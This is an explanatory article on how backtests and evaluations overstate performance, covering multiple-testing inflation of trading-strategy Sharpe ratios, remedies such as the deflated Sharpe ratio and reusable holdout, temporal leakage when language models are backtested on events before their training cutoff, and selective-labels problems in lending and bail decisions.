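| Independent strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

Testing a million strategies instead of 45 only about doubles the best result, but running more trials is much easier than getting more years of data. A rule with only seven on-off settings has 128 versions.

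If a researcher tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data, the chance that at least one shows a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more by luck is about 44%, compared with about 1% for a single strategy. It takes about 235 strategies to raise that chance to 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they warn that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find such a strategy. With 45 strategies, the best one has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, but it often falls short.

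The formula also assumes that the strategies are independent, which they seldom are. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best one. Each rule combined a day of the month to trade, a number of days to hold the position, a loss at which to get out, and a bet on either a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the other 8,799 gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero.

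For 8,800 independent rules, the formula gives a best ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is closer to the result for about 100 independent rules, presumably because many of the 8,800 hold nearly the same positions. One random series isn't enough to determine the exact number, but it suggests that simply counting versions can overstate the inflation.

Another simulation generated 1,000 random series and selected the one that performed best in its first half. Over many repetitions, the selected series had a Sharpe ratio between 1.2 and 2.6 in the first half and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the second. Selecting on first-half performance neither improved nor worsened second-half performance.

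In a simulation by Bailey and colleagues, choosing the series with the best first-half results led to losses in the second half when every series was forced to have the same average over the two halves combined. A series that did well in the first half then had to do badly in the second. They conclude that a good backtest can be a bad sign if nobody has controlled for overfitting. This conclusion depends on profits tending to reverse, which happens in some markets, but in the simulation the constraint on the averages guaranteed it.

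### Keeping some years back

A researcher could set aside the last few years of data and test only the chosen strategy on them. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, doubt that this works for investments. The researcher already knows roughly what markets did in those years and may use that knowledge without noticing. There may also be too little data to divide. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, which would rule out a hold-out for a strategy that trades weekly unless the backtest covers about 20 years. Setting aside the latest years also means designing the strategy without the data most like the future.

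They also object that a hold-out doesn't account for how many strategies the researcher tried. But if she chooses one strategy first and scores it once on data that had no influence on her choice, the number she rejected earlier doesn't bias that score. Bias arises when the score disappoints her and she tries another strategy on the same data, or when a hundred researchers each use the same years once and only the most successful one publishes.

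### Remedies that take account of the trials

The *probability of backtest overfitting* measures how often the strategy that does best in a backtest does worse than most of the others on different data. Bailey and colleagues estimate it from the past returns of every strategy the researcher tried. The *pbo* documentation page for fynance, a finance software library, describes the procedure.

1. Cut the whole period into 16 consecutive blocks of time.
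2. Choose eight blocks for picking a winner and keep the other eight for checking it.
3. Find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the first eight, and see how it ranks among all the strategies in the other eight.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half on the blocks kept for checking. If it's around 50%, the researcher might as well have picked a strategy at random. The method uses every year for both choosing and checking, so the result doesn't depend on which years she happened to hold back. But it compares strategies only with each other, so if all of them lose money, the winner can still rank near the top every time. The method also requires the full series of returns for every version she tried, including those she abandoned.

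The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014) proposed, needs less. It asks whether the winner did better than the best of N worthless strategies would have done by luck. For returns that roughly follow a normal distribution, it is approximately

deflated Sharpe ratio ≈ Φ((SR − SR₀) × √y)

where SR is the winner's annual Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the expected best from luck, and Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A low value means that luck and selection could easily explain the record. The full version also corrects for lopsided returns and for extreme gains and losses, which make a Sharpe ratio less certain.

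Suppose a seller offers the investor a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 over five years. If the strategy was the best of 45 independent trials, SR₀ is 1.0 and the deflated ratio is about 0.99. If it was the best of 1,000, the deflated ratio falls to 0.89, and if it was the best of a million, to about 0.35. These figures assume that the trials' Sharpe ratios varied only as much as chance would produce. In practice, the user enters both the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios, as in fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio*. An investor who must rely on the seller for these numbers can get almost any answer. Harvey (2013) offers a related correction, a "haircut" that lowers a reported Sharpe ratio to account for multiple tests.

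Neither method stops a researcher from learning about the test data as she goes along. The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, tries to prevent this by putting a program between her and the test data, or hold-out. When she requests a model's accuracy, the program calculates it on both the training data and the hold-out. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so she learns almost nothing new about the hold-out. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hold-out figure with random noise added and counts that answer towards a fixed limit. Once she reaches the limit, she needs new data.

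Dwork and colleagues compared an ordinary hold-out with a reusable one on data whose labels were random, so no model could really do better than 50%. When an analyst used the ordinary hold-out both to help choose a model's variables and to score the model, the model appeared to be more than 60% accurate. With the reusable hold-out, the measured accuracy was about 50%.

| Remedy | What it needs to know about the trials |
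|---|---|
| Probability of backtest overfitting | The returns of every strategy tried, in every period |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number of independent trials and how much their Sharpe ratios varied |
| Reusable holdout | No list in advance, but every question about the hold-out must go through the program |

The lender could use a reusable holdout fairly easily by having one department keep the test loans and run the developers' models on them. Withholding share prices from developers would be nearly impossible, because anyone can download them. The mathematical guarantee also assumes many independent cases, which five years of one market don't provide.

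### How strategies did after the backtest

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms written on Quantopian, an online platform, with the algorithms' performance on at least six months of later market data. The backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ones.

Over six months, luck typically moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted these results poorly. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtested performance. That pattern is harder to explain by noise, but it would be expected if users were fitting their algorithms to past data.

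*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) covers 215 strategies that investment banks developed and marketed to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in its backtest. The drop was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which again points to overfitting, since a complex strategy has more settings to adjust. But markets may also have changed after the launch, and other investors may have copied the strategies, so overfitting probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

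By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred machine-learning contests, even though contestants had gone back to the same data many times. The contests were held on Kaggle, where contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. Kaggle decides the final ranking on another part, whose scores they see only at the end. The study checked for overfitting by comparing the two scores.

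The arithmetic in the example of the lender's 20 versions partly explains this. Many contests have thousands of fairly independent test cases and large differences between good and bad models, so luck has little effect on the results. A five-year backtest may also contain thousands of trades, but they are less independent because they all took place in the same few market conditions.

The comparisons also measure different things. Kaggle's two parts usually come from the same pool, so a gap between the scores mainly reflects repeated use of the test. The banks' strategies were judged on later years, so their results also reflect any change in the market. The findings of Roelofs and colleagues therefore give the lender some reassurance about trying many versions, but they don't show how well a model will work on next year's borrowers. If the lender had only 100 test loans, or if repayment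 of all 10,000 depended on how one factory did, its position would be closer to the investor's.

### Random days and consecutive days

A bad choice of validation days can also lead a researcher to pick the wrong strategies during development. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports tests in which Everesteer asked AI agents to rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual order, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. When the validation days were selected at random, the validation score was more than 0.2 higher than the score on private test periods in 26 of 28 runs, which is a large error on this scale.

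When a model predicts 20-day returns, neighbouring days have nearly the same correct answer. The return that starts on a Tuesday shares 19 of its 20 trading days with the one that starts on Monday. If Monday and Wednesday are in the training data, the model can do well on Tuesday without learning anything that will help it next month.

In 115 runs with the validation days in chronological order, the median validation score was 0.009 below the private result. When Everesteer's instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, no run's validation score exceeded its private result by more than 0.049.

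These figures are preliminary. EconoTimes, which published them in December 2026, links to no paper or data and doesn't say whether the same agents took part under each rule. Everesteer also has an interest in the results, since it reports that its own benchmark system beat every agent. The direction of the effect is still believable, because the overlap follows from the calendar.

Other researchers already guard against leakage from training data into test data. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) doesn't let the period of any return it predicts cross from the training data into the test data. It also keeps near-duplicate articles about the same company on the same side of the split if they appeared within 20 trading days of each other. But a chronological split doesn't remove selection, because a researcher who tries 1,000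 strategies on a properly separated year can still pick the one that did best by luck.

### Trading agents built on language models

Language models have made it much easier to produce trading strategies, and early papers often reported that agents built on them beat the market. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) argues that many of these tests covered short periods and only a few stocks. A researcher who chooses which companies and months to report can select a lucky result without changing the agent.

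The FINSABER framework tests strategies over about two decades and more than 100 stocks. On this broader test, most of the agents' reported advantage disappeared. The agents were too cautious when markets rose, so they did worse than holding the stocks, and they took too much risk when markets fell. Some of the early results may have been real for the months they covered, but they were poor evidence about other months.

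Even a long test needs something to compare the agent with. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) replaces the stock in each of an agent's decisions with a random one from the same industry, keeping the day and direction of the trade, and repeats this 1,000 times. If random picks on the same days typically made 20% in a year, an agent's 20% return isn't evidence of skill at picking stocks. The comparison avoids crediting the agent for a rising market, but it doesn't correct for selection if the researcher ran 50 agents and reported only one.

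*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month study of two fleets of agents, gives rules that the researchers adopted after retracting or abandoning some of their claims. They had tried 35 overlapping definitions of a pattern, and one gave a result above zero, which they now regard as consistent with chance. If 35 independent definitions each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 83% of the time. They now require either fixing the definition beforehand or reporting all 35. They also count market days instead of trades, because trades opened on the same day rise and fall together. Counting trades had made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

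Reviews of the field suggest that many papers fall short on more basic points. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, examined 164 conference papers and found that 26.8% acknowledged the danger of using information from the future. Only 1.2% discussed survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed. None of the five biases they looked for concerns the number of strategies tried. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found better practice in 80 studies of systems that place trades, at least in simulation. Fifty reported splitting their data in time order, and 48 reported controls for survivorship bias. The two reviews cover different kinds of paper, so the difference between their results doesn't prove that the field has improved.

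Automation could make trials easier to count, since a program can log every one. In *AQuA* (2026), a language model proposes trading ideas and helps write the experiments that test them. During the search, the model receives only a score on a fixed validation period. In one part of the study, the researchers reserved 2021 to 2025 for a final test, which they ran once, after fixing the configuration.

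*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) applies a similar discipline to its researchers, who froze their plan on 2 November 2026 and recorded every later amendment. They saw no individual forecast or outcome from the final test before scoring it, although they had seen the average return and its volatility. They call this a retrospective hold-out because the prices already existed. Freezing a plan limits the number of trials, but it doesn't remove the influence of outcomes that were in a model's training data.

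## When a language model has already seen the outcomes

Suppose the lender asks a language model to read loan applications from 2019 and predict which borrowers defaulted. Although the model has never seen those borrowers' files, its training text describes the pandemic that began a few months later, including what happened to taxi drivers' earnings. It may therefore rate a taxi driver as a higher risk for a reason no loan officer could have had in 2019. The model could score very well on the old applications, but it will have no such knowledge of later events when it assesses next year's.

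A formula is easier to backtest than a language model. The lender can fit it to loans that had ended by 2018, and then nothing from 2020 can affect its predictions. A language model is already trained when the lender gets it, and retraining it for every test date would usually cost far too much. Its training data end at a date called the *training cutoff*. If the lender tests the model on a date before the cutoff, training text written between the two dates may reveal what happened next. Researchers call this *temporal leakage*.

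### How later information gets in

In the simplest case, the model recalls the outcome. If a tester asks whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, a model with a 2025 training cutoff may repeat what the newspapers reported. The training text can also contain indirect evidence, such as articles from late 2023 that report layoffs but never mention a recession. The taxi driver's case is another example of indirect evidence. Searching the training data for the test question would miss such evidence.

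Search tools can let in later information too. Many forecasting systems look up news before they answer, so testers limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how this fails. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One of the results had the wrong date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

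Even if every page in the Wuhan search was old, the selection of pages could still reveal something about later events. Search engines rank pages partly by clicks and links, as Kong and colleagues point out, and people may have clicked on those pages years after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that this explains the Wuhan results, since they don't know what the same search would have returned in 2018.

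The choice of questions can leak the answer even to a model with no memory of the event. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 might reuse the question because its answer is now known. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". A model that can work out the date of the test can deduce this.

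Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had this sort of flaw, and at least 10% in another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On one dataset of this type, even weak classifiers used shortcuts in the yes-or-no questions to answer more than 80% of them correctly.

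A tester could try to avoid recalled outcomes by using only events after the training cutoff. For a new model there are few such events, and the published cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because in October the press was already discussing a November visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only events after the model's release.

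### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect it memorized the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, argue that this check is uninformative and show it failing on models that should have had no outcomes to memorize.

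One study tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. For each model, it kept only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, then split them into an earlier and a later half. It measured each forecast by its squared error, (P − Y)², where P is the probability the model gave the event and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The model's score was the squared error of a crowd of human forecasters minus its own.

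Four of the five models had significantly lower squared error on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. (Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25.) An auditor who saw this pattern around a cutoff would have attributed it to leakage in all four. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on the same short window, from March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This suggests that the size of the gap depends mostly on the length of the test period.

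They also take the result as evidence that the published cutoffs were right. It seems to be weaker evidence than that, because the shared window leaves out the months just after the older models' cutoffs, when a slightly wrong cutoff would cause leakage. Thirty days is also a shorter gap than Paleka and colleagues recommend. Still, leakage could explain the four failures only if three separate developers had all misstated their cutoffs.

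Zhang and Stadie explain the pattern by dividing a backtest score into three parts:

- *skill*, which is what the tester wants to measure
- *recency*, which is legitimate knowledge that varies with an event's distance from the cutoff
- *leakage*, which is information about the outcome that the model should not have had

A model with a December 2025 cutoff has fresh background knowledge for a question about January 2026, but by July much of that knowledge is out of date. Its forecasts will get worse over those months even though it has memorised none of the answers. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, so a lower score on questions after it could come from outdated knowledge or from the lack of memorised answers.

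Testing a model on more questions does not show how much leakage has improved its score. Suppose its average squared error on events before its cutoff is 0.15. If its error would also have been 0.15 with only legitimate knowledge, there is no leakage. If it would have been 0.20, leakage has reduced the error by 0.05. The test result is 0.15 in both cases, and a million more questions would only make that estimate more precise.

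Comparing a model's error before and after its training cutoff can also fail to detect leakage. Suppose that without leakage the error would be 0.20 before the cutoff and 0.15 after it. If leakage lowers the error before the cutoff by 0.05, the measured error is 0.15 in both periods.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome:

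P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × Y

Here w is the share of the distance covered. If w is 0, nothing has leaked, and if w is 1, the model gives the outcome with certainty. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times what it would have been. The inflation is the difference between the two:

inflation = honest squared error × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest squared error × w(2 − w)

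Suppose a model that hadn't seen the outcome would have given a 20% chance to an event that then happened. Its squared error would have been (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. With w = 0.5, leakage moves the forecast halfway to 100%, from 20% to 60%. The squared error falls to 0.16, so the inflation is 0.48, or 75% of the 0.64 reduction that perfect recall of the outcome would have produced.

| w | Forecast | Squared error | Inflation | Share of full inflation |
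|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.64 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.64 | 100% |

Partial memories inflate the score this much because squaring gives large errors more weight, so the first half of the move reduces squared error more than the second half does. The 75% figure therefore applies only to squared error. On a coding test scored by the share of problems solved, for example, recalling half of the solutions the model would otherwise have missed produces half of the full inflation.

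The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising events. If the model would have given 90% to an event that happened, remembering the outcome perfectly would have improved its squared error by only 0.01. An auditor who finds that 5% of the test questions have leaked therefore can't tell how much the score is inflated without knowing which 5%. The formula's assumption excludes misleading leaks, such as a false early report of an election result.

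### Two ways to measure the inflation

Since the scores are not enough, the auditor needs something to compare them with. Zhang and Stadie propose two references.

A known training cutoff provides one way to measure leakage. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, but its memory of outcomes should stop there. If the error jumps upward at the cutoff, the jump measures leakage. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. It measures leakage only for events close to the cutoff, and it can understate that leakage, because websites may have published little about the most recent few weeks by the time the developer collected the training text. The outcomes of some events just after the cutoff will also have been nearly certain before it.

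The other reference is a clean model, one with no leakage in the test period. If the audited model scores 0.06 better on the earlier events than on the later ones, and the clean model scores 0.04 better, the auditor attributes the remaining 0.02 to leakage and subtracts it from the backtest score. This *difference-in-differences* estimate works even if the clean model is less accurate overall, but its accuracy has to change over time as the audited model's would without leakage. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its accuracy will barely change, and the auditor will mistake the audited model's benefit from that knowledge for leakage.

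Zhang and Stadie tested the methods on leakage they had created. They gave two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, the same further training on about 95 million tokens (pieces of words), mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's covered the same topics with the outcomes removed. Both copies therefore gained recent knowledge, but only the first saw the outcomes.

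On questions without documents, the two copies of the model did about equally well. One document per question reduced the squared error by about 0.01, 16 copies of it by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. At 64 copies, the inflation was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of these results well, but it predicted too much inflation on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had seen.

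The jump method detected the planted leakage at the right date, with a jump of 0.052, compared with a non-significant 0.012 for the clean copy. But the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. One reason for the overestimate is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on every question. This did little harm to its performance on the earlier questions but lowered it on the later ones, where "yes" was more common, which widened the gap between the two periods.

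Comparison with a clean model would not have corrected this overestimate. The simple before-and-after gap was 0.053 for the contaminated copy and 0.001 for the clean one, and the difference is still about twice the true inflation. An auditor of a commercial model could not find a closer match than an identical copy. The methods can therefore detect leakage more reliably than they can measure it, at least when the leaked text is this lopsided.

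### What the methods found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie then tested commercial and open models that nobody knew to have or lack leakage. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with two other companies' models. In a separate test, five models all scored better on the earlier questions, but none showed significant leakage after GPT-5's results were subtracted as the comparison.

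That second result is weaker than it sounds, because only one of the five original gaps was statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only inflation of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. In the planted experiment, sixteen documents stating the answer to each question produced inflation of about 0.04, so the test could easily have missed even that much leakage. Zhang and Stadie say that a null result does not certify a model as clean.

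One comparison did show a sign of leakage. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over such forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

This is fairly good evidence, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no model had a cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with other companies' current models instead, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. They suggest that those models had memorised some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leakage.

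The method also gave the expected result on an older coding benchmark where researchers had already documented contamination. On problems from before their own cutoffs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a solve rate about 9 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison models' results. The result for Claude became marginal once Zhang and Stadie accounted for problem difficulty.

### Instructions, hidden names and date-limited models

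The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only information from before, say, 2016. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models understand what "before" means. They asked GPT-4.1 to order historical events whose years it had already given correctly. It ordered every pair correctly, but only 45% of lists of five events, 10% of lists of ten, and none of the lists of twenty. GPT-5 made no mistakes on lists of any length when it reasoned at medium or high effort.

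Newer models can therefore probably understand the instruction, but they may still be unable to obey it, just as a person who knows who won an election can't forecast it as if she didn't. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite two earlier studies that found leakage despite such instructions.

Another remedy is to hide names and dates so that the model can't tell which company or year a text describes. The same paper reports that removing company names worked for short news headlines, but that models could sometimes identify the company in longer documents. Details about a firm's products, factories and lawsuits can identify it even without its name. Removing those details as well would take away much of the information the model needs to make a forecast without already knowing the outcome.

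Some researchers instead train models only on text from before a given date. A model trained on text up to 2015 hasn't seen what happened in 2016, provided the dates on the text are right. But this approach takes a lot of computing power, limits the training data to documents with reliable dates, and requires another model for each new test date. A good backtest of a small model trained on text up to 2015 may also show only that old news could predict share prices, not how well GPT-5.5 will forecast next year.

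### Checking a forecast claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, propose a system called TimeSPEC, which checks the reasons a model gives for its forecast. It works like this:

1. The model searches for pages from before the forecast date and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A checking program splits the reasons into single claims and establishes when each one first became public.
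3. It throws out claims that became public too late, and the model searches again for earlier evidence to replace them.
4. After a second check, the model writes a final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

To measure leakage, they estimate how much each claim contributed to the forecast by running the model again with different combinations of claims. They then calculate what share of the total came from claims that were too late. If three claims contributed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second was too late, the leaked share is 30%.

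The test used 2,769 yes-or-no questions and three models. When the models were only told to respect the date, the leaked share was 1.0% to 5.2% on questions whose answers could have been in their training data. Adding a date-limited search improved the forecasts but raised the leaked share to 4.7% to 13.1%. TimeSPEC reduced it to 0.8% to 1.8%, and its accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than with the search alone.

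The date-limited search still produced leaked shares of 17% to 19% on questions settled after all three models' cutoffs. The models could not have memorised those answers, so nearly all the leaked claims must have come from the search. This supports Paleka and colleagues' warning with figures rather than examples.

How much checking reduced performance depended on the task. The table lists each method's performance score, where 1 is perfect, followed by its leaked share. The scores use a different scale for each task.

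| Method | Ranking shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | Predicting basketball players' salaries | Predicting US Supreme Court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.815 (11.7%) |
| Date-limited search | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) |
| TimeSPEC | 0.613 (12.2%) | 0.695 (12.8%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

The court forecasts hardly changed, probably because precedents and written arguments were available well before the rulings. The salary forecasts were better than with the instruction alone because the system found earlier contracts to compare. The share rankings got much worse, which makes sense because nobody in early December 2019 could have planned for the pandemic.

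Zhang and colleagues describe the 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. But random rankings would score about 0.5, and they chose the task because it is so hard to predict without knowing the outcomes, so some remaining leakage is hard to rule out. Some of the gap above 0.5 may come from real differences between companies, such as how much debt they had. But TimeSPEC can check only the model's written claims. The model that writes the final forecast still has the outcomes in its memory, and they may influence the forecast without appearing in any claim. Zhang and colleagues accept that the system blocks leaked information without removing it. TimeSPEC also needs many extra searches and model runs for every forecast.

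### Waiting for the outcomes

A *prospective test* asks a model about events that have not happened yet, which is the surest way to prevent it from having seen the outcomes. ForecastBench runs one continuously, drawing a new set of questions every two weeks from forecasting sites and databases. The main drawback is delay, because some questions take months or years to settle, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

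Live tests have other weaknesses. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, so a high score may be weak evidence of general forecasting skill. A model with a search tool can also copy the odds from a betting site and score as well as the crowd without any skill of its own.

Many outcomes also depend on the same few events. A model that made forecasts for 2025 in September 2024 could have based them all on one candidate winning the US presidential election. If that candidate won, the model would have scored better than a more careful one that allowed for both results. When many models are compared, the one with the best score may well have taken this kind of risk, just as the best of many trading strategies may just be lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate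 periods, which makes the wait even longer.

### Whether one good reference is enough

Zhang and Stadie conclude that testers don't have to discard backtests, as long as they have "one defensible reference". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that an auditor with a known cutoff or a clean comparison model can detect large leakage that the usual check would not distinguish from recency. It is less clear that the auditor can work out the correct score. When they tried to extend GPT-4o's jump on the coding benchmark into a correction for the whole test, the result ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the assumptions, so they didn't report a correction.

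A larger version of the planted experiment could refute the claim that one reference is enough. A developer would train two models from scratch, identical except that only one would see text from after the forecast date. The score of the model that had not seen this text would be the correct one. Auditors would have only the other model and a reference that passed all the recommended checks. If their estimates kept differing from the correct score by more than their stated margin of error, one reference would not be enough. The claim would also be in doubt if two references that both passed the checks gave incompatible corrections for the same model. The two results for GPT-5.5, 0.034 and 0.078, are compatible because their margins of error overlap.

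## Outcomes that the historical record does not contain

When a lender refuses a loan, its records can't show whether the applicant would have repaid it. The records show only what followed from the loan officers' decisions, and a model that replaced the officers would make different decisions. A tester who worries that the model has already seen the recorded outcomes can wait for new ones, but waiting won't reveal what would have happened with a refused loan.

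A loan officer had approved each of the 10,000 borrowers in the lender's test. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this situation, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The paper calls it *selective labels* and uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if the judge releases him, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

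### The loans that nobody made

Suppose the lender wants to let the model decide. Of the 10,000 borrowers in the test, the model would approve 9,000, of whom 8,640 repaid. It would also approve 1,000 applicants whom the loan officers refused over the same period, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If all 1,000 had defaulted, 86.4% of the model's 10,000 approved loans would have been repaid. If all 1,000 had repaid, the figure would be 96.4%.

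More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. With a hundred times as many, the lender would have 864,000 repaid loans, 36,000 defaults and 100,000 applicants with no outcome, and the repayment rate could still be anywhere from 86.4% to 96.4%.

The loan officers' own repayment rate was 87.8%, which falls inside the range, so the records alone can't prove that the model would have chosen better. But the lender needs to assume very little to conclude that it would have. In effect, the model replaces 1,000 borrowers, of whom 140 repaid, with 1,000 refused applicants. It does better if more than 14% of those applicants would have repaid, which most lenders would probably believe. Setting interest rates requires a much more precise estimate of how many would have repaid.

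Approved applicants' repayment rate may overestimate or underestimate how often refused applicants with similar files would have repaid. If the refused applicants had also repaid 96% of the time, the total would be 96.0%. An officer may have refused someone for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a phone call in which the employer mentioned layoffs. The refused applicant is then likely to be a worse risk than an approved one with a similar file, and 96.0% is too high. If the officers refused people out of prejudice, 96.0% could be too low.

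### Judges who differ in leniency

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of missing outcomes in judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial in jail. It relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues had already developed a method, called contraction, that uses differences in leniency between decision-makers.

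In a hypothetical example, two judges handle 1,000 cases each. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 90 of them commit a crime or miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, and 72 do. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and the researchers count the riskiest 100 as jailed too. If those 100 include 40 of the 90 who committed a crime or missed court, the remaining 800 include the other 50, compared with 72 among the strict judge's 800. The researchers know all these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 900 defendants.

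The comparison can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge, because there is no record of what the 100 people she jailed would have done if released. It also depends on the two judges hearing similar cases. If the strict judge works the shifts with the most serious cases, the algorithm will look better than it is.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and racial disparities because judges may care about more than the one outcome an algorithm predicts.

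These effects are large, but they come from a simulation. Whenever a simulated rule releases someone whom the judge jailed, the researchers have to assume an outcome. Real judges might also overrule the algorithm. Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. So there are probably errors to correct, but a particular algorithm wouldn't necessarily correct them.

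The lender could use the same method if it assigns applications to its officers at random and some officers approve more than others. It would still learn nothing about applicants whom every officer refuses. Statisticians are still working on the problem, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on the rules of thumb now in use.

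### Weighting old decisions to judge a new rule

Some organisations leave part of a decision to chance and record the odds. A website might show one visitor in five a different advertisement, for example. Such records allow *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how a new decision rule, or policy, would have done from the results of an old one. The simplest method is inverse-probability weighting:

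estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

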